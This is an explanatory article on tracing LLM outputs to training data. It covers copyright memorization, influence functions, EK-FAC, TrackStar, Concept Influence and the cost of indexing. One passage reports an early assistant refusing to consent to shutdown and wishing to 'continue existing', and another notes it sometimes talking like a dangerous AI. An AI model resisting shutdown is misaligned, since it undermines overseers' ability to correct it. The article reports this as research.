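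On this view, Llama 3.1 70B holds a copy of the first *Harry Potter* book, since a few words are enough to retrieve it. As far as present methods can show, it holds no copy of *Sandman Slim*. Other works come out only after hundreds or thousands of attempts. For these, Lemley and Cooper say, the weights probably hold ingredients rather than a finished copy. If the one output in 1,000 that matches the book were stored in the model, the 999 that don't match would have to be stored too.

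Lemley and Cooper admit that this argument is not conclusive. The memorized passage might have a chance of 1 in 1,000 while each alternative has a chance of 1 in 100 million, so it is hardly just one possibility among many. Some searches that always pick the most probable text would find such a passage on the first try. The proposed test therefore depends partly on the search method, and they accept that its result will change as methods improve. The same file of weights could be lawful one year and an infringing copy the next because someone invented a better way to search it. They would prefer a law based only on what a model actually outputs.

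Courts have reached different answers. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics. That decision is under appeal. A London court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not a copy of its training pictures. The cases involved different kinds of model and different evidence, and according to Lemley and Cooper, no US court had yet decided the question. Lemley has represented AI companies in several of the lawsuits the article discusses, though he had no clients as of July 2026. The article's main conclusion does not obviously favor AI companies, since it would make some downloadable models infringing copies unless fair use protects them.

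*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) objects that memorization is a technical property of a model and should not be confused with legal copying. According to Lemley and Cooper, the paper also argues that extraction depends too heavily on the prompt to show what the weights contain, much as software that reconstructs a picture from a brain scan adds information of its own. The tests on unseen books are good evidence against this second argument. When researchers prompted models in the same way with books that resembled the training data, such as later sequels in the same series, the chance of an exact continuation was never higher than about 1 in 10 quadrillion, so the prompt alone could not have supplied the extracted text. These tests don't settle whether memorization should matter legally, and Lemley and Cooper largely sympathize with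 their critics on policy.

A model can also learn from a book that it cannot recite. When Lemley and Cooper prompted Llama 3.1 70B with the first few sentences of *Sandman Slim*, it wrote a different story but correctly named the narrator James Stark, nicknamed Sandman Slim, though neither name was in the prompt. The model might have learned the names from the novel or from reviews and fan pages, and a search for matching words cannot show which.

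## Anthropic's 2023 study of influence in models of up to 52 billion parameters

A search for matching words can't show what a model learned from a text that it doesn't repeat. Researchers at Anthropic and the University of Toronto tried to measure this in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., August 2023), the study that Anthropic left out of its reply to the Copyright Office. They estimated how much individual training texts affected four language models with between 810 million and 52 billion parameters, or weights. The largest models anyone had analyzed this way before were image models with 300 million parameters.

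The researchers used influence functions, which estimate the result of a leave-one-out test without running it. Frank Hampel introduced the idea to statistics in 1974, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted it to neural networks in 2017.

### Giving one example slightly more weight

The goal of training is to find the weights that minimize the average loss over all N training examples. At those weights, the gradient of the average loss is zero, since otherwise a small step could lower the loss further. Adding ε times one example's loss to the average makes that example count slightly more than the others. Its own gradient, g, is usually not zero, so the old weights are no longer the best ones. They have to change until the overall gradient is zero again.

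How far they move depends on how quickly the slope changes along the way, which is what the Hessian, H, records. The Hessian is a table with one row and one column for every weight. Each entry gives the amount by which the gradient for one weight changes when another weight increases slightly. If the weights shift by a small amount Δθ, the gradient of the average loss goes from zero to about HΔθ. The extra emphasis on the example contributes εg, and the two must cancel:

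HΔθ + εg = 0, so Δθ = −εH<sup>−1</sup>g

Multiplying by H<sup>−1</sup>, the inverse of the Hessian, undoes multiplying by H, much as dividing by 5 undoes multiplying by 5. Where the loss curves steeply, the weights need to shift less to restore the balance.

Let f be the quantity of interest, such as the logarithm of the probability the model gives an answer, and let a be its gradient. The shift Δθ changes f by about a·Δθ, or −ε a·H<sup>−1</sup>g, where the dot means multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. Every example already counts for 1/N of the average, so setting ε to −1/N removes the example and setting it to 1/N adds a second copy.

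A model with a single weight is simple enough to check by hand. This one predicts the same number, θ, for every example, with a loss of ½(θ − x)² on an example x. For the data 1, 2, 3 and 10, the best θ is the mean, 4. The gradient for the last example is 4 − 10 = −6. The Hessian is 1, because the gradient θ − x rises by 1 whenever θ does. The formula therefore gives Δθ = 6ε. Dropping the 10 corresponds to ε = −1/4, so the estimated shift is −1.5 and the estimated new θ is 2.5, whereas the true mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

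The formula gets this wrong because it assumes θ keeps moving at its initial rate of 6 per unit of ε. As the 10 loses weight, the other numbers make up more of the average, and the rate climbs to about 10.7 by the time the 10 is gone. With a million numbers instead of four, the error from dropping one would be about one part in a million. Dropping a large share of them at once would make the error large again.

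Estimating the change in output from the change in weights adds another error. The model's loss on the number 3 is ½(4 − 3)² = 0.5, and the gradient of that loss is 1. The formula therefore predicts that dropping the 10 will lower the loss by 1.5, to −1, which is impossible for a squared quantity. The loss actually stays at 0.5, because θ moves from 4 to 2, which are equally far from 3.

### What the formula measures in a real model

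A language model violates the formula's assumptions more seriously. Developers stop training before the loss reaches its lowest point, and many different sets of weights may be about equally good. The Hessian may then have no inverse, or the loss may curve downward in some directions, so the weights have no lowest point nearby to move to. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research into how models work, notes that this original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice.

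Grosse and colleagues replaced H with a closely related table, the Gauss-Newton Hessian, G. It treats the model's outputs as if they changed linearly with the weights, and the approximation of the loss it gives never curves downward. They also added a small constant, λ, along the diagonal of G, a step called damping, so that the result has an inverse. The influence of a training text on an answer is proportional to −a·(G + λI)<sup>−1</sup>g, where I is a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

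*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) showed that, after this repair, the formula describes nudging a finished model to fit one example slightly better or worse, while penalties keep its weights, and its outputs on the rest of the training data, close to where they were. That is different from never having trained on the example. A page that the model saw early in training might have changed what it learned from every later page, as the astronomy page did to the travel guide in the two-document model, and a nudge at the end can't reproduce that.

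### Replacing one enormous table with small ones

A model with a billion weights has a Hessian with a billion billion entries, and the Gauss-Newton version is just as large. Grosse and colleagues therefore used an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature).

EK-FAC ignores interactions between layers, which leaves one smaller table for each layer. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its table still has 16 trillion entries. But for any one token, the gradient for a weight is the signal entering through that weight multiplied by the gradient at the output it feeds. EK-FAC treats these two numbers as statistically independent, so it can keep one table for the 1,000 inputs and another for the 4,000 outputs, and approximate any entry of the large table by multiplying an entry from each. Together the two small tables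 have 17 million entries.

The products can be inaccurate estimates of how steeply the loss curves. The two tables also define 4 million separate directions in which the layer's weights can move, so EK-FAC keeps those directions but measures the curvature along each one from data. This "eigenvalue correction" adds 4 million numbers, for a total of 21 million, or about five times the number of weights in the layer. Storing them takes a lot of memory but is possible. For the 52-billion-weight model, Grosse and colleagues saved memory by splitting the small tables further, which slightly reduced accuracy. Researchers still use the method, for example in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026).

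Preparing the tables is slow, but it happens only once per model. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports timings for a tiny language model with about 1.6 million weights. Preparation took 1.17 hours, after which scoring 500 training texts against one output took 3.6 seconds. An older method called LiSSA, which approaches the answer through many small corrections, needed 1.25 hours for every output.

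Bao and colleagues also compared each method's ranking of the texts with a ranking from a slower numerical solution. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, EK-FAC scored 0.61, LiSSA 0.52 and a plain comparison of gradients, without the Hessian, 0.22. Grosse and colleagues had similar results on their 810-million-weight model, where EK-FAC about matched LiSSA and beat the plain comparison. They checked each method against the nudge that Bae and colleagues described, because retraining would have taken too much computation. Both tests therefore measure how well EK-FAC carries out the repaired formula, not whether the formula predicts what retraining would do.

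### Which texts and layers the study covered

Once the Hessian was tractable, most of the remaining computation was for the training texts. Each text needs its own gradient, g, and calculating gradients for the whole training set would have cost as much as training the model, which Grosse and colleagues estimated at millions of dollars. A naive method would also repeat the calculation for every new output.

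They tried two ways around this. One was to shortlist the 10,000 texts that shared the most distinctive words with the output, using a formula closely related to the one that ranks documents in OLMoTrace. This took little computation, but it relied on the assumption that influential texts share words with the output, which was one of the things the researchers wanted to test.

The other was to take texts without filtering and reuse each gradient. A training text's gradient does not depend on the output under study, so the software can calculate it once and compare it with dozens of outputs before discarding it. To fit all the outputs' gradients into memory, the researchers compressed them, with little loss of accuracy. They estimated that for most outputs, about 5 million unfiltered texts would contain as many highly influential ones as the shortlist did, and they scanned at least 10 million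 for most of their experiments. At 512 tokens each, 10 million texts contain about 5 billion tokens, a fraction of the training data. The researchers acknowledge that they probably missed texts more influential than any they found. That matters little for spotting general patterns, but a scheme for paying authors would need to find most of the influential texts.

The study covered only the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately and contain most of a model's weights. It left out the attention layers, which carry information from one token to another. When Bao and colleagues dropped the attention layers from their own test, EK-FAC's agreement with the slower solution fell from 0.61 to 0.52. They considered this drop acceptable for large models.

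The four models had only been pretrained, but many of the outputs came from conversations with an early AI assistant that was larger than any of them and had been trained further. The results therefore concern how a model became able to write an answer, and don't explain why the assistant gave that answer instead of another.

### How widely influence was spread

Grosse and colleagues scaled their scores so that a score of 1 means one more copy of the text in the training data would multiply the probability of the output by about 2.7. A score of 0.1 means an increase of about 10 percent. They plotted the highest scores for eight outputs of the 52-billion-parameter model. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and none reached 1.

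That is small compared with the total effect of training. If an untrained model chooses among 50,000 tokens at random, the logarithm of the probability that it writes a particular 20-token answer is about −216. If training raises this to −20, the training data as a whole has added 196, and a text with an influence of 0.1 accounts for about one part in 2,000 of that increase. Grosse and colleagues concluded that the model had learned these answers from the combined effect of many texts.

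The influence was unequal, however. The highest scores followed a power law, in which very large values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. In the 22-billion-weight model, the top 1 percent of texts supplied between 12 and 52 percent of the total positive influence, depending on the output. The researchers call this a crude measure and suspect that it understates the concentration. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a summary for general readers, describes the result as somewhere between splicing together a handful of examples and drawing on millions. But 1 percent of 10 million texts is still 100,000, too many for a useful list of citations.

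These figures support CCIA's view that a typical work contributes very little, at least for passages of 512 tokens. They don't show whether the same is true of larger units of data. A book of 100,000 tokens would fill about 195 such passages, and their small effects might add up to a noticeable one.

The result was different for memorized text. The researchers chose six famous passages that the assistant could complete, and in each case the most influential texts contained the exact words. For the Gettysburg Address, the top text was a near-complete copy of the speech, with a score of 0.452. For the opening line of *Anna Karenina*, the top text was a review that quotes the line while discussing another novel, with a score of only 0.009. The score is probably low because the line is so common that one more copy hardly matters. A low score can therefore mean either that a text is irrelevant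 or that it is one of many copies of the right source.

In the assistant's ordinary answers, the researchers found no clear case of copying, such as a whole sentence or the sequence of ideas in a paragraph. They could have missed subtler kinds of memorization.

### From shared words to shared meaning

In one conversation, the assistant refused to consent to being shut down and said it would like to "continue existing and learning". For the 810-million-parameter model, the 20 most influential texts shared short phrases with this answer but little else. One was a news article arguing that an Israeli government without a majority had no right to "continue existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential text was a scene from a science-fiction novel in which the computer Hal says it enjoys working with humans. Another was a story about a man dying of thirst in a desert, face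 to face with a snake.

The table gives more examples from near the top of each model's list, with their scores.

| Output | 810 million weights | 52 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal to trade some harm for more helpfulness | Comment on misinformation that uses the phrase "race to the bottom" (0.681) | Article on designing safe goals for AI (0.126) |
| Solution to a word problem about selling clips | Legal document about clips in an elevator accident (0.411) | Explanation of a puzzle about average numbers of friends (0.081) |
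| Superintelligent AI's plan for making paperclips | The word "paper", repeated over and over (0.910) | Article on machines becoming self-aware (0.075) |
| Statement that the Consumer Price Index measures inflation | Economics notes that name the index (0.122) | Economics questions and answers that name the index (0.055) |

Simple facts were an exception to the trend. For the inflation question, both models' lists included texts that state the answer, and Grosse and colleagues say this was common for factual questions at every model size. In each pair, the larger model's text also has the lower influence score. This is consistent with larger models drawing less on each text but using more texts, though a few hand-picked examples can't establish that as a rule.

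If the pattern is real, it limits what a tool like OLMoTrace can find. The desert story shares no distinctive phrase with the assistant's answer, so a search for matching words would not have found it. It would also be hard to convince people that the story's author deserves credit for what the assistant said about being switched off.

The lists may look more sensible than the raw results were. When nearly all of a text's influence came from a few tokens, the text often seemed irrelevant to the output. The researchers labeled such texts spurious and usually left them out of the examples, though they admitted they didn't know whether the influence was real or an error in the method. Paid reviewers who saw the full lists for seven outputs, including the suspect texts, still judged most of the top texts relevant. Readers expect a source to be relevant, but relevance doesn't prove that the text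 changed the output.

The shift toward meaning also appeared across languages. The researchers took the ten most influential English texts for the shutdown answer and for a sentence on what water is made of, then translated the two outputs into Korean and Turkish. In the smallest model, the English texts had almost no influence on the translations, but their influence grew with each increase in model size. An English author whose work has never appeared in Korean might therefore influence a large model's answer in Korean.

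On average, influence was spread about evenly across the layers, but its location varied with the kind of output. For memorized quotations and simple facts, it was mostly in the upper layers, which are closest to the choice of the next word. For math and code, it was mostly in the middle layers. When the researchers counted only the middle layers, the top text for the inflation question was an overview of economic indicators that didn't name the Consumer Price Index. Many earlier studies analyzed only the final layer to save time, so they would probably have missed such texts.

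### Word order and invented facts

A training text scored highly only if it presented its information in the same order as the output. To test this, Grosse and colleagues invented a country whose first president was Zorald Pfaff. They gave the model the words "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" and measured which made-up training texts would make the name more probable. Reworded versions worked well as long as the name came last. "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia" had much less influence. Deleting everything after the name made no difference, which showed that the remaining influence came from the name alone and that the reversed sentence would teach the model nothing about who was president.

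Translation showed the same effect. For an English passage followed by its Chinese translation, the most influential texts mostly had English first and Chinese second. The researchers report that reversing that order cut the influence by at least a factor of ten, although in their printed example it fell only from 0.116 to 0.030. The Chinese text alone scored 0.020.

Anthropic's researchers suggest that a model processes words it has already read in its lower layers and predicts the next words in its upper layers. If so, training on a sentence that begins with "Zorald Pfaff" would change how the model reads the name, but not how readily it produces it. They caution that a real training run might link reading the name and producing it in ways that a small change to a finished model can't capture.

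The Astrobia test also shows that a high score is not evidence that a text was in the training data, since none of the test sentences were. The formula estimates how adding a text to the training data would affect the model, whether or not the model was trained on it, so anyone using it to trace sources also needs the training data.

Grosse and colleagues also used the scores to investigate why the assistant sometimes talked like a dangerous AI. For the largest model, the top texts were mostly science fiction and articles about the risks of AI, which suggests that the assistant was imitating descriptions of dangerous AI. If it had been making its own plans, one might expect texts about complex planning to appear, but none did. The researchers call this weak evidence, because a model could have learned to plan from so many texts that no single one would stand out. Crediting authors is difficult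 for the same reason. Influence functions work best when the influence is concentrated in a few texts, so they may not identify any particular author for a skill that a model learned from millions of pages.

### Tracing a fine-tuned model back to its early training

Grosse and colleagues noted that their models were much smaller than the best of 2023, that they searched only part of the data and part of each model, and that they left out fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. They also left open whether the effect of a small change to a finished model is a good guide to what happens in training. Later experiments with retraining have examined that question. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) found that high-scoring texts in small models were relevant on average but often did not state the fact in question.

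Bao and colleagues addressed the influence of early training texts on fine-tuned models. The usual formula doesn't work directly on a fine-tuned model if fine-tuning has replaced the final layer, for example to turn a model that predicts words into one that sorts reviews into good and bad. The formula needs the gradients of the early training texts, which depend on a kind of output the new model no longer produces.

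Their multi-stage influence function follows the effect through both stages. A training text shifts the weights of the original model. Fine-tuning starts from those weights, so part of the shift carries over to the fine-tuned weights and then to the answer. In the formula, this means using two inverse Hessians, one for each stage:

influence ∝ a·(H<sub>fine</sub> + αI)<sup>−1</sup> H<sub>early</sub><sup>−1</sup>g

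The term g comes from the original model and a from the fine-tuned one. The constant α sets how strongly fine-tuning is assumed to hold the weights near their starting point. Real fine-tuning usually has no such rule, but Bao and colleagues found that the weights stayed close anyway in the two pairs of models they checked. The distance between the old and new weights was at most 8 percent of the size of the old ones.

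Anthropic's researchers tested the method by asking a model with 560 million weights factual questions and looking for the training sentences that state the answers. With light damping, the method found these sentences more often than a keyword search or the ordinary one-stage formula did. With heavier damping, it did little better than a plain comparison of gradients, so its accuracy depends on a setting the user must choose. The researchers described even the best results as "far from perfect retrieval".

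In a case study, Bao and colleagues asked dolly-v2-3b, a chatbot with about 3 billion weights, where fortune cookies originated. It wrongly answered "China". The Wikipedia article with the highest influence score says that the cookies are not a Chinese tradition and that a very similar cookie existed in Kyoto in the 19th century. If the score is right, a text can help cause an answer that it contradicts, perhaps because it often mentions fortune cookies and China together. A footnote to this article would then be correct as contributive attribution, but it would not corroborate the answer. The example is weak evidence for the method, though, because the researchers had first narrowed the candidates to articles similar in meaning to the question, so any top-ranked article was likely to be about fortune cookies or a related subject.

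### Tracing a trait instead of a sentence

An influence function starts from exact words, which can be a drawback for an engineer who wants to know why a model has become rude or dangerous in general. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answered a question about revenge by recommending a weapon, and also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. The ordinary influence function linked the answer to groups of training texts about legal terms, tax relief and food, which matched some of the wording but had nothing to do with the violence.

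Concept Influence replaces the answer's gradient, a, with the gradient of a quantity measured inside the model. As a model processes text, each layer passes a long list of numbers to the next. Researchers can often find a combination of increases and decreases in these numbers, called a direction, that goes with a trait such as "evil". The formula then estimates which training examples push the model furthest in that direction. For the revenge answer, it identified texts about crime, conspiracy theories and historical oppression.

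Kowal and colleagues checked their rankings by retraining, which is practical for fine-tuning on a small dataset. They fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on four datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half contained one kind of bad example: strange opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or faulty math. They then removed the highest-scoring examples, trained again, and had another language model rate how "evil" the answers were. On all four datasets, removing examples chosen by Concept Influence lowered this rating more than removing those chosen by the ordinary formula. Keeping only the most influential examples raised it. The model scored about 1 out of 100 for evil after training on all of the insecure code data, but about 10 after training on a small, highly ranked part of it.

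The paper's well-known speed-up of more than 20 times comes from two simpler methods derived from Concept Influence, not from Concept Influence itself. The table shows how long each method took to score 1,000 examples.

| Method | Time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary influence function | 1,161 seconds | – |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds | None |
| Projection Difference | 142 seconds | 8.2 times |
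| Vector Filter | 57 seconds | 20.4 times |

Vector Filter runs each training example through the model and measures how far the model's activations point in the direction of the trait. Projection Difference also subtracts the result for the model's own answer to the same prompt, so an example scores highly only if it would teach the model something new. Neither method uses a Hessian or weight gradients. The times for the two slower methods leave out preparing the Hessian, so the real difference in speed is larger.

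The fast methods work best when the training examples resemble the behavior under study. On a real collection of conversations, Vector Filter was the most successful method. A model trained on the 5 percent of examples it rated safest followed instructions as well as one trained on the full set, and scored 0.8 for evil instead of about 2.3. But when the harmful examples were wrong answers to math problems, which don't look evil, Vector Filter sometimes found none of them, and Projection Difference was less reliable than influence functions. Kowal and colleagues therefore recommend the slower, gradient-based methods when the training data and the behavior are very different.

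The failure on math mistakes occurs because the fast methods measure only how much an example resembles a trait. They do not estimate what would happen if the example were missing, so they offer only a clue to contributive attribution. They also need a trait defined in advance, which makes them better suited to cleaning up training data than to finding the source of a fact. But their speed makes it practical to search much more text. At the rates in the table, and on the same hardware, scoring the 10 million texts in Anthropic's study would take Vector Filter about a week and the ordinary formula more than four months.

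## Google's search of a full pretraining corpus, and the cost for larger models

Anthropic's researchers scored only a fraction of their models' training text, but *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) describes a search of a smaller model's entire training text. The team, working at Google DeepMind, trained a model with 8 billion weights for two full passes over the English part of C4, a public collection of web text. They then searched all 365 million passages, about 160 billion tokens, for those behind 5,415 factual answers.

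Google's method, TrackStar, uses a version of the influence formula. Anthropic's researchers discarded each training text's gradient after comparing it with the outputs under study, so they had to recalculate the gradients to study a new output. TrackStar compresses and stores the gradients, so Google had to calculate them only once and could then use them to trace any later answer.

### From a passage to 65,536 numbers

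The gradient of an 8-billion-weight model has about 8 billion numbers. Storing one takes 16 gigabytes, according to *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026). At that size, the gradients for all of C4 would fill almost 6 million terabytes. TrackStar reduces each gradient to 65,536 numbers.

It first divides each number in the gradient by its typical size, because some weights have large gradients for almost any text and would otherwise outweigh the rest. The optimizer, the part of the training software that sets how far each weight moves, already tracks these typical sizes.

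The next step is random projection, which shortens a long list of numbers while roughly preserving how similar any two lists are. Suppose a passage's gradient is (3, 1) and an answer's is (2, −1). Their dot product is 3 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 5. Random projection estimates this by applying the same random plus and minus signs to both lists, adding up each list, and multiplying the two sums. With the signs (+, +), the sums are 4 and 1, and their product is 4. With (+, −), the sums are 2 and 3, and their product is 6. The other two patterns give 4 and 6 again, so the average over all four is 5, the correct answer. A list of 8 billion numbers has far too many patterns to try, but a random sample gives a good estimate. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving the error means storing four times as many sums.

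TrackStar uses random numbers from a bell curve instead of random signs. The gradient of one layer might be a table with 4,096 columns and 16,384 rows. Projecting the whole table to 4,096 numbers would require 275 billion random numbers. TrackStar instead shrinks the rows and columns separately to make a 64-by-64 table, which also has 4,096 entries but requires only 1.3 million random numbers. It does this for 16 parts of the model, which gives 16 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers in total.

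TrackStar then makes two corrections. The first reduces the effect of features that all the questions share. If every question about geography contains the words "is located in the following country", passages with similar wording will score well for all of them, even passages about a different country. TrackStar finds roughly the 1,000 strongest shared features among the 65,536 and gives them less weight. The second correction scales every gradient to the same length, because long passages tend to have large gradients and would otherwise rank highly for almost any question.

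In symbols, the compressed gradient is

s = R<sup>−1/2</sup> P (g / √V)

where g is the original gradient, V contains the squares of the typical sizes, P is the random projection and R describes the shared features. R does the job of the Hessian in Anthropic's formula. The score is the dot product of the passage's s and the answer's s, after scaling both to length 1.

Without the last two corrections, a passage stating the fact appeared among the ten highest-scoring passages in C4 for only 1.5 percent of questions. Scaling the gradients to equal length raised this to 39.3 percent, and reducing the shared features raised it to 51.5 percent. But Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of which features to reduce is somewhat subjective. The method could credit different passages for the same answer if it were scored alongside a different set of questions, which would be a problem for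 a payment scheme.

### Stating a fact and influencing an answer

Each test question was a sentence to complete, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:". The researchers looked for passages that affected the probability of the correct ending, whether or not the model would have chosen it. They judged the results in two ways, which correspond roughly to corroborative and contributive attribution.

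For the first, they used another language model to judge whether a passage stated the fact. In a manual check, that model was wrong about 13 percent of the passages it accepted and 11 percent of those it rejected. For the second, they trained the finished model for one more step on a single passage and measured how much the probability of the correct ending rose. They averaged this rise over the top ten passages for each question.

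| Search method | Questions with a passage stating the fact in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 84.5% | 0.83 percentage points |
| Search by similar meaning (Gecko) | 82.6% | 0.54 percentage points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 percentage points |

Keyword search, which doesn't use the model, was much better than TrackStar at finding a page that a reader could use as a source, but the passages TrackStar found had about two and a half times as much effect on the model.

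The researchers ran a second test to check whether keyword search had simply chosen weak examples of pages stating the fact. They used 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia, in which an existing dataset marks the ones that state each fact. Training on the marked sentences raised the probability of the answer by 0.52 percentage points on average, compared with 0.90 for the sentences TrackStar chose, many of which don't state the fact.

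The second measure does favor TrackStar, however, because one step of training moves the weights according to the passage's gradient, which TrackStar compares with the answer's gradient. The test also can't show what a passage contributed earlier. If the model learned a fact thoroughly when it first trained on a page, another step on that page will have little effect. Deng and colleagues describe a similar bias in influence functions, which can rank a training text as unimportant because the model already predicts it confidently. The result is therefore good evidence about what would change the finished model, but weaker evidence about which passages shaped it.

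The individual passages show how text can influence a model's output without supporting it. For "Disneyland is named after: Walt Disney", the top passage says that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw, which has nothing to do with Disneyland but follows the same pattern of a place named after a person. For the statement that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the second passage is a comment praising a song by Alemayehu Eshete with "Addis Ababa" in its title. The model may have predicted the city from the man's first name.

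Other passages support the answer indirectly. For the claim that Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema's native language was Dutch, the top result gives his birthplace as Amsterdam. Some results seem to be errors. The top result for "Cadillac was formed in the city of: Detroit" is an advertisement for a podcast about comics and 1990s nostalgia. Chang and colleagues suspect that long or repetitive passages sometimes score highly because many small, loosely relevant effects add up.

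For facts that appear in 100 to 1,000 passages of C4, nearly 40 percent of TrackStar's top ten passages stated the fact. About another 40 percent contained at least part of a name from the fact. The proportions fell for the most common facts, perhaps because the model had learned them early and its final gradients no longer reflected them.

Tracing can also help explain mistakes. The model got 1,592 of the questions wrong, and for 28.5 percent of these TrackStar found a passage that supported the model's answer. Many of those answers were actually correct. For instance, the dataset lists Ricky Gervais as a comedian and the model answered "actor", but he is both. For most of the other mistakes, the passages matched only part of a name, which suggests that the model was guessing.

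Searching the full collection also showed that good results on a short list are poor evidence that a method can search a whole training set. TRAK, an established gradient method, had done well in earlier tests where it had to pick the right sentence from about 300. Chang and colleagues reproduced this result: TRAK scored 0.401, on a scale where 1 means that a sentence stating the fact always comes first. When they gave it all 19.6 million sentences, its score fell to 0.001. On the same full set, TrackStar scored 0.365 and keyword search 0.592.

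### A narrower gap in larger models

Chang and colleagues repeated the Wikipedia test with models of 154 million and 1 billion weights, and at several points during training. TrackStar's top results contained the fact more often as the models grew and were trained on more text. They conclude that more capable models rely more on texts that contain the facts. This is plausible, but another possible explanation is that a better model's gradients are less noisy.

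Compression may have hidden some of the improvement and made the gap look larger than it is. For the two smaller models, storing more numbers per passage had almost stopped helping by 65,536. The 8-billion-weight model was still improving at that point, but the index for C4 already took up 87 terabytes and the researchers ran out of memory. With only three model sizes, it is hard to say whether the gap would close for the much larger models of 2026.

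### What a search would cost for a 70-billion-weight model

Suppose a developer wanted the same kind of index for a model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text, about the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and its training set. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token. Running the model forward takes two, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward through the model to find the gradients takes about four. The total is

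6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

That is about 820 times as much computation as one pass over C4 with Google's model. It is also about as much as it took to train the 70-billion-weight model, assuming training used each passage once. The computation needed for indexing and training grows in the same way, so building an index takes roughly as much as one extra training run, whatever the size of the model.

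Measurements from current software agree with this estimate. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library from the University of Illinois and Google that calculates gradients for individual training texts. On four Nvidia H200 chips, the library processed 8.6 passages per second for a model with 72 billion weights. Each passage had 512 tokens, so each chip handled about 1,100 tokens per second. At that rate, 15 trillion tokens would take 3.8 million chip-hours, or 16 days on 10,000 chips. Renting the chips at $3 an hour each would cost about $11 million.

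This figure is for a plain comparison of gradients. With EK-FAC, the Hessian approximation Anthropic used, the speed fell to 7.2 passages per second, which raises the total to 4.5 million chip-hours. The test covered only 512 passages, so start-up work probably took a larger share of the time than it would in a long run. But longer passages need somewhat more computation per token.

dattri-LLM was 3.2 times as fast on average as the fastest competing library, partly because it avoids full gradients where it can. For one token, a layer's gradient is a table made by multiplying every input signal by every output gradient. The software can keep the lists of input signals and output gradients instead of the table. In the 72-billion-weight model, one kind of layer has 8,192 inputs and 29,568 outputs, so the table has 242 million entries, while the lists for all 512 tokens of a passage have 19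 million. The table would be smaller for passages longer than about 6,400 tokens, and the software uses whichever form needs less work for each calculation. It can also skip adding up the weights' gradients, a step that training needs but tracing doesn't. On a small model, including that step made the calculation 7 to 19 percent slower.

A separate measurement gives a similar total. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) built an index for Apertus-70B, a model whose weights and training data are public. Indexing 3.8 million examples from its fine-tuning, each cut to at most 512 tokens, took 186 to 200 hours on two H200 chips. If every example had 512 tokens, indexing 15 trillion tokens at the same rate would take about 3 million chip-hours. Many examples were probably shorter, so the true figure would be higher.

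### Storing and searching the gradients

Fifteen trillion tokens make 7.3 billion passages of 2,048 tokens. An index that stored 4,096 two-byte numbers per passage would take up 60 terabytes. But TrackStar stored 16 times as many numbers per passage, and the size of its index implies that each took four bytes. The table applies several methods' storage per passage to all 15 trillion tokens.

| What the index keeps | Size per passage | Total for 7.3 billion passages |
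|---|---|---|
| 4,096 two-byte numbers | 8 kilobytes | 60 terabytes |
| Heo and colleagues' compressed gradients | Up to 16 kilobytes | Up to 120 terabytes |
| LoRIF, smaller setting for a 70-billion-weight model | 94 kilobytes | 690 terabytes |
| TrackStar's 65,536 numbers | 262 kilobytes | 1,900 terabytes |
| LoRIF, larger setting for the same model | 377 kilobytes | 2,800 terabytes |
| Uncompressed gradients | 140 gigabytes | 1 billion terabytes |

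The estimate of 60 terabytes is therefore optimistic for the methods researchers have tried at this size. Even 2,800 terabytes would fit on fewer than 100 drives of 30 terabytes each, which would cost little compared with the chips.

The two newer methods save space in different ways. LoRIF approximates each compressed table as one column multiplied by one row, so it stores 128 numbers for a 64-by-64 table instead of 4,096. This loses detail but leaves room to start with a larger table. When Li and colleagues applied a test like Google's extra training step to Apertus-70B, the smaller LoRIF index found more influential examples than an older method whose index was more than five times as large. The larger LoRIF index did better still.

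Heo and colleagues keep only the sign of each number, plus a few numbers for the overall scale. A sign takes one bit, so 16 kilobytes can hold about 130,000 signs, compared with 8,000 two-byte numbers. On models with up to 32 billion weights, their method matched the rankings from uncompressed gradients about as well as other methods did with 100 times the storage. This result shows that the compression loses little, but it doesn't show whether the uncompressed rankings were right.

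Searching the index costs much less than building it. LoRIF's smaller index for Apertus-70B took 222.5 seconds to score 1,000 answers against 3.8 million examples. At that rate, scoring them against 7.3 billion passages would take about 119 hours on one chip, or seven minutes on 1,000 chips that each held part of the index. At $3 an hour per chip, that is 36 cents per answer. Once the index existed, a court could easily afford to trace 50 disputed outputs, but a chatbot service that traced a million answers a day would pay about $360,000 a day.

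A developer could also avoid storing the gradients. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) presents a free library that can calculate each training text's gradient, compare it with a fixed list of answers and discard it. This needs no lossy compression and hardly any disk space. But each new list of answers needs another pass over the training data, so the method suits one large investigation but not a service that answers questions every day.

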